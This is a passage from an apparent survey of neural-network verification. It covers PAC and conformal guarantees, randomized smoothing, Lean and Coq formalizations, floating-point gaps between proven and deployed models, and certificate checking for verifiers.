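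Ackerman and colleagues allow only noncomputable numbers as inputs, meaning numbers that no program can approximate to arbitrary precision, and have the learner choose a fraction as the cutoff. Fractions are computable, so an input can never equal the cutoff. The restriction on inputs excludes 0.5, $\sqrt{2}$ and every other number whose digits a program can calculate, but a number drawn at random from an interval is noncomputable with probability 1.

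If some rule in a given class fits the training data perfectly, and a program can evaluate the rules in the class, then a program can provably find a rule that makes no errors on that data. It tries a list of rules in turn, and the search is certain to end because at least one of them fits.

Requiring a learner to come with a guarantee about new inputs can make a class of rules impossible for any program to learn. Ackerman and colleagues construct a class that is learnable in the usual statistical sense, in which enough examples make a large error unlikely. But no program can learn it if the program must return a rule from the class and the number of examples it needs must be computable.

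Each rule in the class corresponds to a computer program that eventually halts. The inputs are programs too, and the rule for program $z$ labels program $n$ with 1 if both halt after the same number of steps. Suppose a computable learner existed for this class, and that $M$ examples were enough for it. We could then find out whether any program $n$ halts:

1. Give the learner $M$ copies of the example "$n$ has label 1". It returns the rule for some program $z$.
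2. Run $z$ until it halts, as every program in the class does, and count its steps.
3. Run $n$ for the same number of steps.

If $n$ halts, some rule fits the examples perfectly, so the learner must have found a $z$ that halts after exactly as many steps as $n$. If $n$ has not halted by the time $z$ does, it never will. This procedure would solve the halting problem, and Turing proved that no program can.

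A learner that can run as a program may still lack a usable guarantee. Ackerman and colleagues construct a learner for the cutoff rule that reaches any desired accuracy, given enough examples from a broad family of distributions. But no program can calculate, for every accuracy level, how many examples are enough.

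## Statistical guarantees

How many examples a learner needs is a statistical question. Statistical guarantees take a different form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error (the share of future inputs it gets wrong) is at most ε, if future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. For a cat classifier, such a guarantee limits how often its answers are wrong, which a robustness proof cannot do. It doesn't require a formal definition of a cat, because the labels in the sample supply the right answers.

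### Testing one finished model

Let $D$ be the distribution that produces inputs with their correct labels, and let $L(f)$ be the probability that a model $f$ mislabels an input from $D$. Nobody knows $L(f)$, but a tester can run $f$ on $n$ independent cases from $D$ and record the observed error $\hat L(f)$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed error is much too low:

$$P\big[L(f) > \hat L(f) + t\big] \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

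Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives $t = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.001, $t$ is 0.0186, or about 1.9 percentage points. If the model mislabels 500 of the 10,000 cases, the tester can report a true error of at most 6.9%.

In this report, the 6.9% is a probability about the next input, and the 0.001 is a probability about the draw of the test cases. At most one test in a thousand would produce a sample so lucky that the reported limit is false. Once the test is over, the limit is either true or false, and δ describes only how reliable the method is.

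The calculation works for any distribution and for a model of any size, but the test cases must not be used to choose the model. If a developer tries 1,000 models on the same 10,000 cases and keeps the best, the margin has to hold for all 1,000 at once, so it grows to 2.6 points.

Very low failure rates need far more trials. If a system fails with probability ε, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. To support a rate of one in a billion, which is the order that aviation rules require for catastrophic failures, at 95% confidence, the tester needs

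$$(1-10^{-9})^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-9})} \approx 3.0 \times 10^9.$$

Three billion trials at one per second take 95 years. A single failure raises the number of trials required to about 4.7 billion, and retraining the model means starting again.

### PAC learning

Leslie Valiant's definition of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, from 1984, moves the guarantee from one model to the learner. Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, state it for a class $C$ of possible rules. The class is PAC learnable if there are a learner $A$ and a function $g$ such that, for every distribution μ and every true rule $c$ in $C$, a sample $S$ of at least $g(\varepsilon,\delta)$ independent examples gives

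$$P_{S}\Big[\,P_{x \sim \mu}\big[A(S)(x) \ne c(x)\big] \le \varepsilon\,\Big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is over the next input, and the outer one is over the training examples. A bad draw of examples may produce a bad model ("probably"), and even a good draw produces a model with some errors ("approximately").

Their example is a blood test. Patients have a disease exactly when the level of some protein is at or below an unknown cutoff $t$. The learner sets its own cutoff at the highest level it has seen in a sick patient. This is never above $t$, so it mislabels only patients whose levels fall between the two cutoffs. Suppose a range of levels just below $t$ contains a share ε of all patients. If at least one training example falls in that range, the error is at most ε. The chance that all $n$ examples miss it is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, the same expression as for failure-free trials.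 For an error of at most 1% and δ = 5%, 299 patients are enough.

Tassarotti and colleagues found a gap in the textbook version of this argument, which is that a stretch containing exactly ε may not exist. Suppose the level is 0 for half the patients and 1 for the other half, the cutoff is 0.5, and ε is 0.25. Every stretch ending at the cutoff then contains either half of the patients or none. The proofs of a closely related result in three standard textbooks either make this mistake or omit the hardest step. The result is true, and Tassarotti and colleagues proved it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

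The theorem printed in their paper, however, requires one example too few. With levels spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a cutoff of 1, the chance that 298 examples leave an error above 1% is $0.99^{298}$, or 5.004%. The printed statement is therefore slightly false, and the version Lean accepted presumably differs from it. Anyone who relies on a checked proof still has to read the formal statement.

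For richer classes of rules, the usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The blood-test cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1, since no cutoff can label the lower of two levels healthy and the higher one sick. Under some technical conditions, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

### Bounds that a computer has checked

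*Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) presented MLCert, a system for proving such bounds in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). Its repository, OUPL's *MLCert* (2018), defines "verified machine learning in Coq" as "learning with certified generalization guarantees". Generalization means performing as well on new inputs as on the training data.

Their theorem extends Hoeffding's inequality to models whose error is measured on the same data used to choose them. If the parameters can encode $|H|$ different models, the chance that training accuracy exceeds true accuracy by more than ε is at most $|H|\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. The theorem holds for any training method, so it also covers networks trained in outside software.

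Bagnall and Stewart applied it to small networks that read handwritten digits, with 240,000 training examples and 40,000 test cases. The table gives the networks' measured accuracy and the resulting lower limit on their true accuracy.

| Precision of each weight | Training accuracy | Limit from training data | Test accuracy | Limit from test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 92.5% | 77% | 92.6% | 91% |
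| 16 bits | 95.8% | 53% | 95.7% | 94% |

The 16-bit network is more accurate, but the limit from its training data is much worse because its parameters take up 127,104 bits and so can encode $2^{127{,}104}$ models. By the same formula, a network with 10 million 16-bit weights would need about 5.5 billion training examples to reduce the margin to 10 points. The limit from test data doesn't depend on the number of weights, so an ordinary test set usually gives a better guarantee.

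Later proofs cover infinite classes. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved a bound based on how closely a class of functions can match random plus and minus signs. A class that can match coin flips can match almost any data, so a good fit to the training data reveals little. If $R_n$ is this measure and all values lie between $-b$ and $b$, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function's average on the sample is within

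$$2R_n + b\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

of its true average. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, added about 30,000 lines of Lean covering sharper methods. People planned the proofs and the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote them, in about 500 hours of supervised work.

This work has exposed conditions that textbooks leave out. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) constructs a class with a VC dimension of 1 and a learner that always fits its training data but does not satisfy the PAC definition. The usual proof fails there because it relies on an event that may have no well-defined probability. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) proves in Lean that the events in the usual proof have probabilities whenever a model's output depends on its parameters and input in a suitably regular way. Neural networks with a fixed architecture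 meet that condition, so this failure does not affect them.

No proof in Lean can establish the assumption about the data. Sonoda and colleagues' theorem has the form "for every distribution μ, if the sample consists of $n$ independent draws from μ, then …". Lean checks the whole implication, but it cannot check whether a particular hospital's patients are independent draws from a single distribution. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) makes this division unusually clear in a table of its claims. Lean has checked several of the claims, but the table lists the key assumption about the data as "not formalized" and a "named hypothesis".

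### Checking a model that someone else trained

In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) imagines a seller who offers a model for $1,000,000 and reports 80% accuracy. The buyer can check that figure with a modest test set, but the test cannot show whether 80% is good, since another model of the same kind might reach 95%.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, turned this into a definition. A model $h$ is ε-good for a class $H$ if

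$$L(h) \le \min_{h' \in H} L(h') + \varepsilon.$$

The buyer and seller exchange messages, and then the buyer accepts a model or rejects the deal. A class is PAC verifiable if an honest seller can get an ε-good model accepted with probability at least 1 − δ, and no dishonest seller, however much computing power it has, can get a worse one accepted with probability above δ. The definition is useful only if checking requires less data than training, or data that is easier to obtain.

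If some model in the class is known to be perfect, the buyer only has to test the model on offer. Otherwise the seller must show that every model in the class has at least a certain error rate. For the blood test, the seller can do this by naming a single level $a$. Suppose the labels are noisy, and 15% of all patients are sick with a level above $a$, while another 15% are healthy with a level at or below $a$. Any cutoff at or above $a$ mislabels the second group, and any cutoff at or below $a$ mislabels the first. So no cutoff has an error below 15%, and the buyer can confirm this by estimating the two percentages from a small sample.

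The number of samples the buyer saves by checking a model instead of training one depends on the class. Shafer reports that for some classes of VC dimension $d$, the number of samples needed for checking grows with $\sqrt d$, while the number needed for training grows with $d$. In one method, the seller sends a simplified description of the whole distribution, and the buyer tests whether random cases fit it. For every class, the buyer needs at least on the order of $\sqrt d$ samples, and Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class for which checking takes nearly as many samples as training.

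Goldwasser and colleagues contrast PAC verification with cryptographic proofs that a company ran the agreed training program. PAC verification addresses whether the data were good and whether a correctly trained model performs well, while the cryptographic proofs establish neither. However, PAC verification concerns the model's average performance, whereas a self-proving model would have to prove each answer separately.

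### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any trained classifier that gives each label a probability:

1. Collect 99 labelled cases that played no part in training. For each, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct label.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
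3. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most 0.7, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the model gives a photograph 55% for cat, 35% for dog and 10% for fox, the answer is {cat, dog}.

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) sets out the proof, which uses only the ranking of the scores. Suppose the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. Then the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%, and in that case the set contains the correct label. The proof does not require the model to be accurate, though a poor model produces large sets.

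This guarantee has one probability instead of two, taken over the 99 old cases and the new one together. A developer who collects the 99 cases once and keeps using them will get a long-run rate typically about 3 percentage points above or below 90%.

The 90% is also an average over inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a method can reach it by covering every familiar case and missing every unfamiliar one. A hospital could have 90% coverage overall and none for patients with a rare condition. Coverage of 90% for every possible input would be better, but *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states a theorem that conformal methods cannot achieve this without degenerate sets. In the extreme case, a degenerate set contains every label, so it always includes the correct one but gives no information about which one that is.

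### Robustness by sampling

Randomized smoothing uses statistics to prove local robustness, the region property that verifiers prove by deduction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Start with any classifier $f$ and define a new one, $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often when random noise is added to the input. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in each pixel. If $f$ gives the winning label with probability at least $p > 1/2$, then $g$ returns that label for every input within a Euclidean distance of

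$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it.

This theorem has no exceptions, but nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it. Suppose $f$ answers "cat" on 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a picture. By Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.001, $p$ is at least 98.4%, with 99.9% confidence. If σ = 0.25 and brightness runs from 0 to 1, the radius is about 0.54.

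The δ here concerns the noise, which the program generates itself, so the certificate needs no assumption about where pictures come from and stays valid when they change. The user can make δ smaller by drawing more noise samples. But someone who certifies 10,000 pictures at δ = 0.001 should allow for up to ten false certificates on average. The certificate covers $g$ rather than $f$, and a deployed program can only estimate $g$ by a vote, so it may occasionally return a label different from $g$'s or give no answer. Like other robustness proofs, the certificate does not rule out $g$ being wrong throughout the ball.

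### When the inputs change

All the other guarantees above assume that future cases resemble the sample. If the distribution changes from $D$ to $D'$, the error can rise by as much as the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. If 5% of next year's inputs are entirely new in kind and the rest are as before, the 6.9% limit on the error rises to roughly 12%. But a sample from $D$ contains no information about how far $D'$ will be from $D$.

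*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) measured how distribution shift affected coverage on data from the COVID-19 pandemic, with a target of 90%. Coverage ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% on validation data from the original distribution and from 12% to 100% on later data. Continually adjusting the prediction sets as results arrived restored average coverage but made the sets much less informative.

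Other repairs replace the assumption with a weaker one. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) lists several. One applies when labels become more or less common but the inputs with each label look the same as before. For example, a disease may spread without changing its symptoms, but someone still has to judge whether the symptoms have stayed the same.

Good test results also don't show how a model will behave on data that differs from the test data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Models in the same set scored about the same on the usual tests but differently on stress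 tests, such as artificially corrupted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

For example, suppose one picture in a thousand was taken at night, and two models give the same answers except on night pictures, which the first always gets right and the second always gets wrong. Their true error rates differ by 0.1 percentage points, too little to detect with a margin of 1.9 points. On a camera used only at night, their error rates would be 0% and 100%. A region property about night pictures could have distinguished the models, but only if someone had known how to write it.

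### Whether this counts as verification

In *Verification of Neural Networks for the masses*, Komendantskaya (2019) divided the field into general properties of learning algorithms, such as generalization, and properties of one trained network, such as robustness, and counted both as verification. People who take verification to mean proof about every input have reason to object, because a statistical guarantee permits an error on any particular input. A network can meet such a guarantee and still have adversarial examples, which may be so rare under $D$ that they barely affect the error, but an attacker doesn't draw inputs from $D$.

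An advantage of this guarantee is that it concerns the task people care about, so a constant classifier that passes a robustness check will usually fail to meet it. Bagnall and Stewart also see expected error as a natural specification for a classifier inside a larger verified system. For example, if a network that controls a car's brakes has a small enough error, one might prove that the car stops safely with high probability.

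*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, compares formal verification with conformal methods and concludes that "Neither orders the other". Formal verification covers every case in an explicit model or set of changes, while conformal methods give a probability under an assumption about the data. The survey recommends using both and stating which parts of a system each one covers. That seems right, and users of a statistical guarantee also need to know ε, δ and the source of the sample.

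Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, raise a more basic objection by asking whether a machine can derive the guarantee from its recorded data alone, without a global assumption such as independent draws from one distribution. No finite record implies such an assumption, so a proof that uses it has to add it as an axiom. They argue that this is circular when the target is itself a probability. If a machine forecasts a 30% chance of rain, the outcome doesn't reveal whether 30% was the true probability. To count its errors, the machine would have to group days by their true probability, which is what it was trying to learn.

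The charge of circularity does not apply to the cat classifier, because each label shows directly whether an answer was wrong, though the assumption is still unproved there. Kim and Kang accept that PAC bounds are useful in practice, and their own example of learning without the assumption is very limited. In it, a machine learns how often a sentence occurs in a complete, finite record of everything people have said or written up to some date, which it can do by counting. They acknowledge that the result does not cover sentences that have never occurred, so it provides no guarantee about new inputs.

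A tester can make the assumption true when sampling from a fixed collection of data. If a hospital uses a random number generator to pick 10,000 scans from an archive of a million labelled ones, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the archive, whatever scans it contains and however they were collected. The hospital can then state a limit on the model's error over those million scans. Extending the limit to next year's patients requires a judgement that they will be similar, because the proof does not establish that similarity.

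## Whether a proof covers the model that is deployed

A hospital that tests its model on archived scans counts the mistakes of the program it runs, so the resulting limit on mistakes already accounts for rounding and software bugs. A deductive proof is usually about a function on exact real numbers, and it covers the running program only if each of the several steps from that function to the program is correct. Any step that people rely on without proof is part of the trusted base.

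*Vehicle* (2024) has a small example in which the steps are easy to see. A network controls a car. It receives the current and previous readings of the car's position, $x$ and $x'$, and returns a velocity $y$. The designers want the car to be safe, and they write this as a property with positions in metres:

$$-3.25 \le x, x' \le 3.25 \ \Rightarrow\ -1.25 < y + 2x - x' < 1.25.$$

Analyzing the network alone cannot show whether a car that obeys this formula is safe, because that depends on how the car moves. The formula also has to change before a verifier can use it.

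### From metres to input numbers

The network takes inputs between 0 and 1, but the readings run from −4 to 4 metres, so ordinary code replaces each reading $x$ with $(x+4)/8$. In the network's units, the permitted region runs from 0.09375 to 0.90625, and the formula about the output has to change to match.

Suppose both readings are 3 metres and the network returns a velocity of 0. Then $y + 2x - x'$ is 3, which violates the property. If the person preparing the verifier's input rescales the region but doesn't change the formula, each reading becomes 0.875 and the expression is also 0.875, which satisfies the property as encoded. A sound verifier might then prove the property in the file even though the controller violates the one the designers wrote.

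*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls this problem the embedding gap. Let $e$ be the code that turns real-world quantities into input numbers, $f$ the network, and $u$ the code that turns its outputs back into real-world quantities. A proof about the whole program then needs three lemmas:

1. The network $f$ has some property stated over input numbers.
2. If so, the combination of $e$, $f$ and $u$ has a property stated in metres, or whatever units the designers use.
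3. If so, the program that contains this combination does what its users want.

The tools in the verification competition address only the first.

ACAS Xu, the aircraft system, has the same gap. Its engineers think in distances, angles and speeds, but Alberti and colleagues point out that the property files for the verifier Marabou contain rescaled numbers. They wrote the properties in physical units instead and had their platform build the conversion into the network. The verifier PyRAT gave the same answers as before. *Vehicle* describes a language of the same name in which the designer states the property in metres, together with the conversion rule, and a compiler writes the verifier's file. Both methods remove a manual step, but the software that replaces it becomes part of the trusted base.

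Some quantities are hard to translate into a form a verifier can handle. If a program codes "no" and "yes" as 0 and 1, a verifier can check the two values separately, but 20 such inputs have more than a million combinations. The usual shortcut is to allow every number from 0 to 1. A proof over that range covers both answers, but a counterexample at 0.97 corresponds to neither and may be a false alarm.

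The verifier's file must also describe a counterexample instead of correct behaviour, so someone has to negate the property. For the car, the negation is that $y + 2x - x'$ is at most −1.25 *or* at least 1.25. If the writer puts "and" by mistake, no number can meet both conditions, so the verifier will correctly report that no counterexample exists, whatever the network does.

### What the files mean

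The competition states its properties in the language VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes serious faults in the first version. Besides limiting each query to one network, that version had no formal syntax, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. Users could not specify whether the numbers were exact or rounded. The language also had no formal semantics (a definition of the exact mathematical problem each query stands for), so nobody could prove that a solver answered queries correctly.

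Version 2.0, published in May 2026, has a formal grammar, a type for every input and output, and a formal semantics. It also allows several networks in one query, so people can compare networks without first merging them into a file that nobody would deploy. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda to check that it is consistent. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new language, although some tools used the old language when they could not read constructs in the new one.

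A VNN-LIB query refers to a network in a separate file, usually in the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format, which still has no formal semantics. The ONNX documentation defines convolution, a basic operation in image networks, only as an operator that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For details of some operators, it refers readers to other software. A working group formed in 2024 to write a semantics for part of ONNX, but Roy and colleagues say it has announced no release date.

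They work around this with what they call a network theory, a list of definitions that any network format must supply, including the number types it allows and the function each file computes. A query then has an exact meaning, provided that someone supplies these definitions. For ONNX, the most important definition, that of the function a file computes, is only informal.

Creating the ONNX file can also introduce errors. Developers usually train a network in other software, such as PyTorch, and then export it. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) notes that an exporter that records the operations of one run can miss what the program would do on other inputs. It also warns about conventions such as how to pad the edges of an image. If the exported file pads differently from the original program, a proof about the file concerns a different function. Cryptographic proofs of inference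 can show that a server ran a particular computation, but not that the computation matches what the developers trained.

### The order of a sum

Computers usually store the numbers in a network in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. The common double-precision format keeps 53. It can represent $2^{53}$ and $2^{53} + 2$ but not the number between them, so a computer that adds 1 to $2^{53}$ rounds the result back down to $2^{53}$. As a result,

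$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad \text{but} \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

In exact arithmetic, the order of addition doesn't affect a sum, but in floating-point arithmetic it can, because intermediate results are rounded. Every neuron computes a sum, often with hundreds of terms, and an ONNX file does not fix the order of addition. Graphics processors divide sums among parallel units, so the order can vary between two runs on the same machine.

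The theoretical model (the function on exact numbers) and the deployed model (what the machine computes) differ for several reasons. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls this difference the implementation gap. Software may choose among several algorithms for the same convolution, merge layers to save time, or use a mathematical library that rounds incorrectly. The paper cites a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers repeated a training run on different platforms. That figure includes differences in the trained weights, so it doesn't measure how much the outputs of one trained network vary across platforms.

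Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness for this reason. Suppose we want a classifier to give a certain label throughout a region $D$. Let $f(x)$ be the amount by which that label's score exceeds the highest rival score in the theoretical model. Let $r(x)$ be the set of values that the deployed model might compute for the same quantity; it is a set because the order of addition may vary. Then a verifier is

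- *theoretically sound* if a "yes" implies that $f(x) \ge 0$ for every $x$ in $D$;
- *practically sound* if a "yes" implies that $z \ge 0$ for every $z$ in $r(x)$, for every $x$ in $D$ that the machine can represent.

A verifier that does its own calculations exactly avoids errors in reasoning about $f$, but this isn't enough to make it practically sound, because the machine computes $r$.

Many verifiers guard against rounding by computing an interval for each sum, with the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up. Szász and colleagues proved that this interval always contains the exact sum, whatever order the verifier adds in (Proposition 6.1). The lower end is also a valid limit for the deployed machine if the verifier happens to use the order that gives the smallest result the machine could produce, and the upper end is valid if the verifier uses the order that gives the largest.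 They also proved that if the machine may add in any order, then for some sums a verifier using some other order gets an interval that misses a possible result (Proposition 6.2).

The sum above illustrates both. A verifier that computes $(2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1$ never rounds, so its interval is $[1, 1]$. This contains the exact answer, 1, but not the 0 that the deployed machine may return. A verifier that computes $(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53}$ gets $[0, 2]$, which contains both 0 and 1.

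Simple rules for choosing the order of addition, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the smallest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. They tested eight well-known verifiers on networks designed to expose the problem, and none was practically sound. They expect a practically sound verifier to need strong assumptions about the machine. For example, if the machine always adds in one known order, interval bounds are practically sound as long as the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules.

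Some verifiers may not be theoretically sound. Szász and colleagues treat tools based on CROWN, the linear-bound method, as theoretically sound, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, among the tools that ignore rounding in their own calculations as well as in the network's. If Murray is right, α,β-CROWN could in principle report that a property holds when it doesn't, even for the theoretical model.

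### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded a property's limits. If the car's readings may go up to 3.25 metres, one tool could report a counterexample just above 3.25 while another proved the property for every reading up to 3.25, and both answers would have counted as correct.

In 2026 the organizers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs. They ran the network on every reported counterexample in the same version of ONNX Runtime, 1.26.0, and checked whether the output violated the property. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool that reported the counterexample still received full points, but the organizers did not use its answer to penalize another tool that reported a proof.

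Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. It makes the results reproducible, but they concede that it "cannot provide an implementation-independent notion of validity" for borderline cases, where the same input may be a counterexample on one machine but not on another. This matters less to a designer than to a referee, because a car whose safety depends on the last few digits needs a wider margin anyway.

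### Checking the solver's work

The solver is itself a large program with bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a collection of small networks with hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reports a proof for one of them must be wrong. It exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying such tools directly as "close to infeasible".

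A certificate makes it unnecessary to trust the solver. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two inputs lie between 0 and 1, and two neurons compute $z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - \tfrac34)$. The property is that $z_1 + z_2 \le \tfrac12$. The straight line above the graph of ReLU gives $z_i \le \tfrac14 x_i$ on this region, so four inequalities are available:

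$$z_1 \le \tfrac14 x_1, \qquad z_2 \le \tfrac14 x_2, \qquad x_1 \le 1, \qquad x_2 \le 1.$$

If we multiply the first two inequalities by 1 and the last two by $\tfrac14$, then add all four, the $x$ terms cancel and leave $z_1 + z_2 \le \tfrac12$. These multipliers are the main part of the certificate. Finding good multipliers for a large network may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and a comparison of fractions. The checker must also confirm that the first two inequalities follow from the definition of ReLU.

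Whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution, the Farkas lemma guarantees that multipliers exist that combine the inequalities into a contradiction, such as $0 \le -1$. When a solver splits a problem into cases, the certificate is a tree with one list of multipliers for each final case.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou. The checker rejected 77 of the final cases because the multipliers did not produce a contradiction, although the solver's overall answers were right. The checker was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers, so it had rounding problems too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) replaced it with one that calculates exactly, and proved the new checker's core mathematics, including its use of the Farkas lemma.

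*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that certificates take up a lot of memory and that solvers have to switch off some of their optimizations to produce them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a method that shrinks certificates by 37% to 82% on average. It also reports that there have been only a handful of attempts so far to make verifiers produce proofs.

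A user of certificates doesn't need to trust the solver, but must still trust the checker and the translation of the two files into inequalities. The inequalities describe exact arithmetic, so the certificate does not cover rounding in the deployed model.

### A certifier with its own proof

For simpler methods, people can formally verify the program that certifies the network. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) does this for the approach of Leino and colleagues. The program multiplies together the maximum amount each layer can amplify a change. This calculation, done once per network, gives an upper limit $L$ on how fast the top score's lead over a rival can change. The program then certifies an answer at radius $\varepsilon$ if the top score's lead over every rival exceeds $L\varepsilon$.

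Tobler and colleagues wrote the program in Dafny, which checked a proof that every certified answer is robust. They showed that the earlier, unverified certifier had two bugs and a rounding problem. One bug made it certify any answer whose scores were all equal, even though the slightest change could alter the label. On a network prepared to trigger the other bug, it reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust within a distance of 1.58, but the team found harmful changes within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. The earlier certifier also used a method that can underestimate $L$, so it would have been unsound even without the bugs.

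The new certifier calculates with exact fractions, but its proof assumes that the network does too. Murray, a member of the same team, later tested how much this matters. Three networks with ordinary training had certified inputs that the deployed model classified differently after a change of between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ in size, which is far too small to be of practical interest. At the usual radii, a search starting from certified test images found no false certificates for these networks. But when an adversary could choose the weights, the search found false certificates for 24 of 9,549 certified test images on an altered handwriting network that was still 98.33% accurate. On a similarly altered network for colour photographs, it found 370, or 7.9% of those certified.

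So ignoring rounding may do little harm in practice for networks from a trusted source. But the certifier cannot distinguish such a network from an altered one, because its calculation leaves out rounding.

Murray's remedy is to include rounding in the check. It isn't enough to use a larger $L$, because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new check has three parts. Let $\hat m(x)$ be the lead that the deployed model computes at the input $x$, let $E_1$ limit the effect of rounding on the lead at $x$, and let $E_2$ limit it at every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The certifier accepts $x$ only if, for every rival label,

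$$\hat m(x) - L\varepsilon - E_1 - E_2 > 0.$$

Moving from the deployed model to the theoretical one at $x$ reduces the lead by at most $E_1$, moving to the nearby input reduces it by at most $L\varepsilon$, and returning to the deployed model reduces it by at most $E_2$. If the lead is 1, $L$ is 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the old check passes with 0.4 left over, and the new one passes if the rounding limits $E_1$ and $E_2$ add up to less than 0.4. The formula for the rounding limits is valid for any order of addition, but the computer-checked proof covers only one order.

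The table gives the share of test examples that a network classifies correctly and the certifier accepts. In the last column, the certifier also runs the network in higher precision before deployment to measure how much rounding actually occurs, which allows tighter limits.

| Task | Ignoring rounding | Including rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
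| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The drop is small except on the photographs. Network size does not explain the exception, because a network of the same design dropped less than one point on handwritten characters. The photographs have many input values and the radius is small, so the bounds on rounding error are large compared with the change that the certificate covers.

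The certifier rejected every false certificate that the searches had found. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, assuming some standard facts about matrices, but the program that applies it is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The theory also assumes that the machine rounds each operation in the standard way, so it does not cover software that merges operations or chips that use their own methods. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many accelerators use, the certifier accepts nothing because the rounding limits are too large.

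### One definition for running and proving

George and colleagues designed TorchLean to close several gaps at once. A developer defines a network in the proof assistant Lean, and TorchLean translates the definition into a single graph of operations. Both the program that runs the network and the proofs refer to that graph. The graph can represent a function on exact numbers, on intervals, or on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which the team described bit by bit in Lean. An outside solver such as α,β-CROWN can supply a certificate, which Lean checks against the graph.

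There is then no exported file whose meaning might differ from the original's. But code for graphics processors and the real chip's arithmetic are outside Lean. George and colleagues assume that both agree with the graph. Developers can test this assumption but have not proved it.

The system is also slow, and its demonstrations are small. Lean confirmed 6 of 30 properties of a digit classifier, while an unchecked solver on a graphics processor reported 13. Even for those 6, Lean used its fast built-in floating-point arithmetic, which it cannot prove anything about, so that arithmetic is also part of the trusted base. In another test, one stage of designing a controller took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with the bit-by-bit arithmetic.

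### Avoiding floating point

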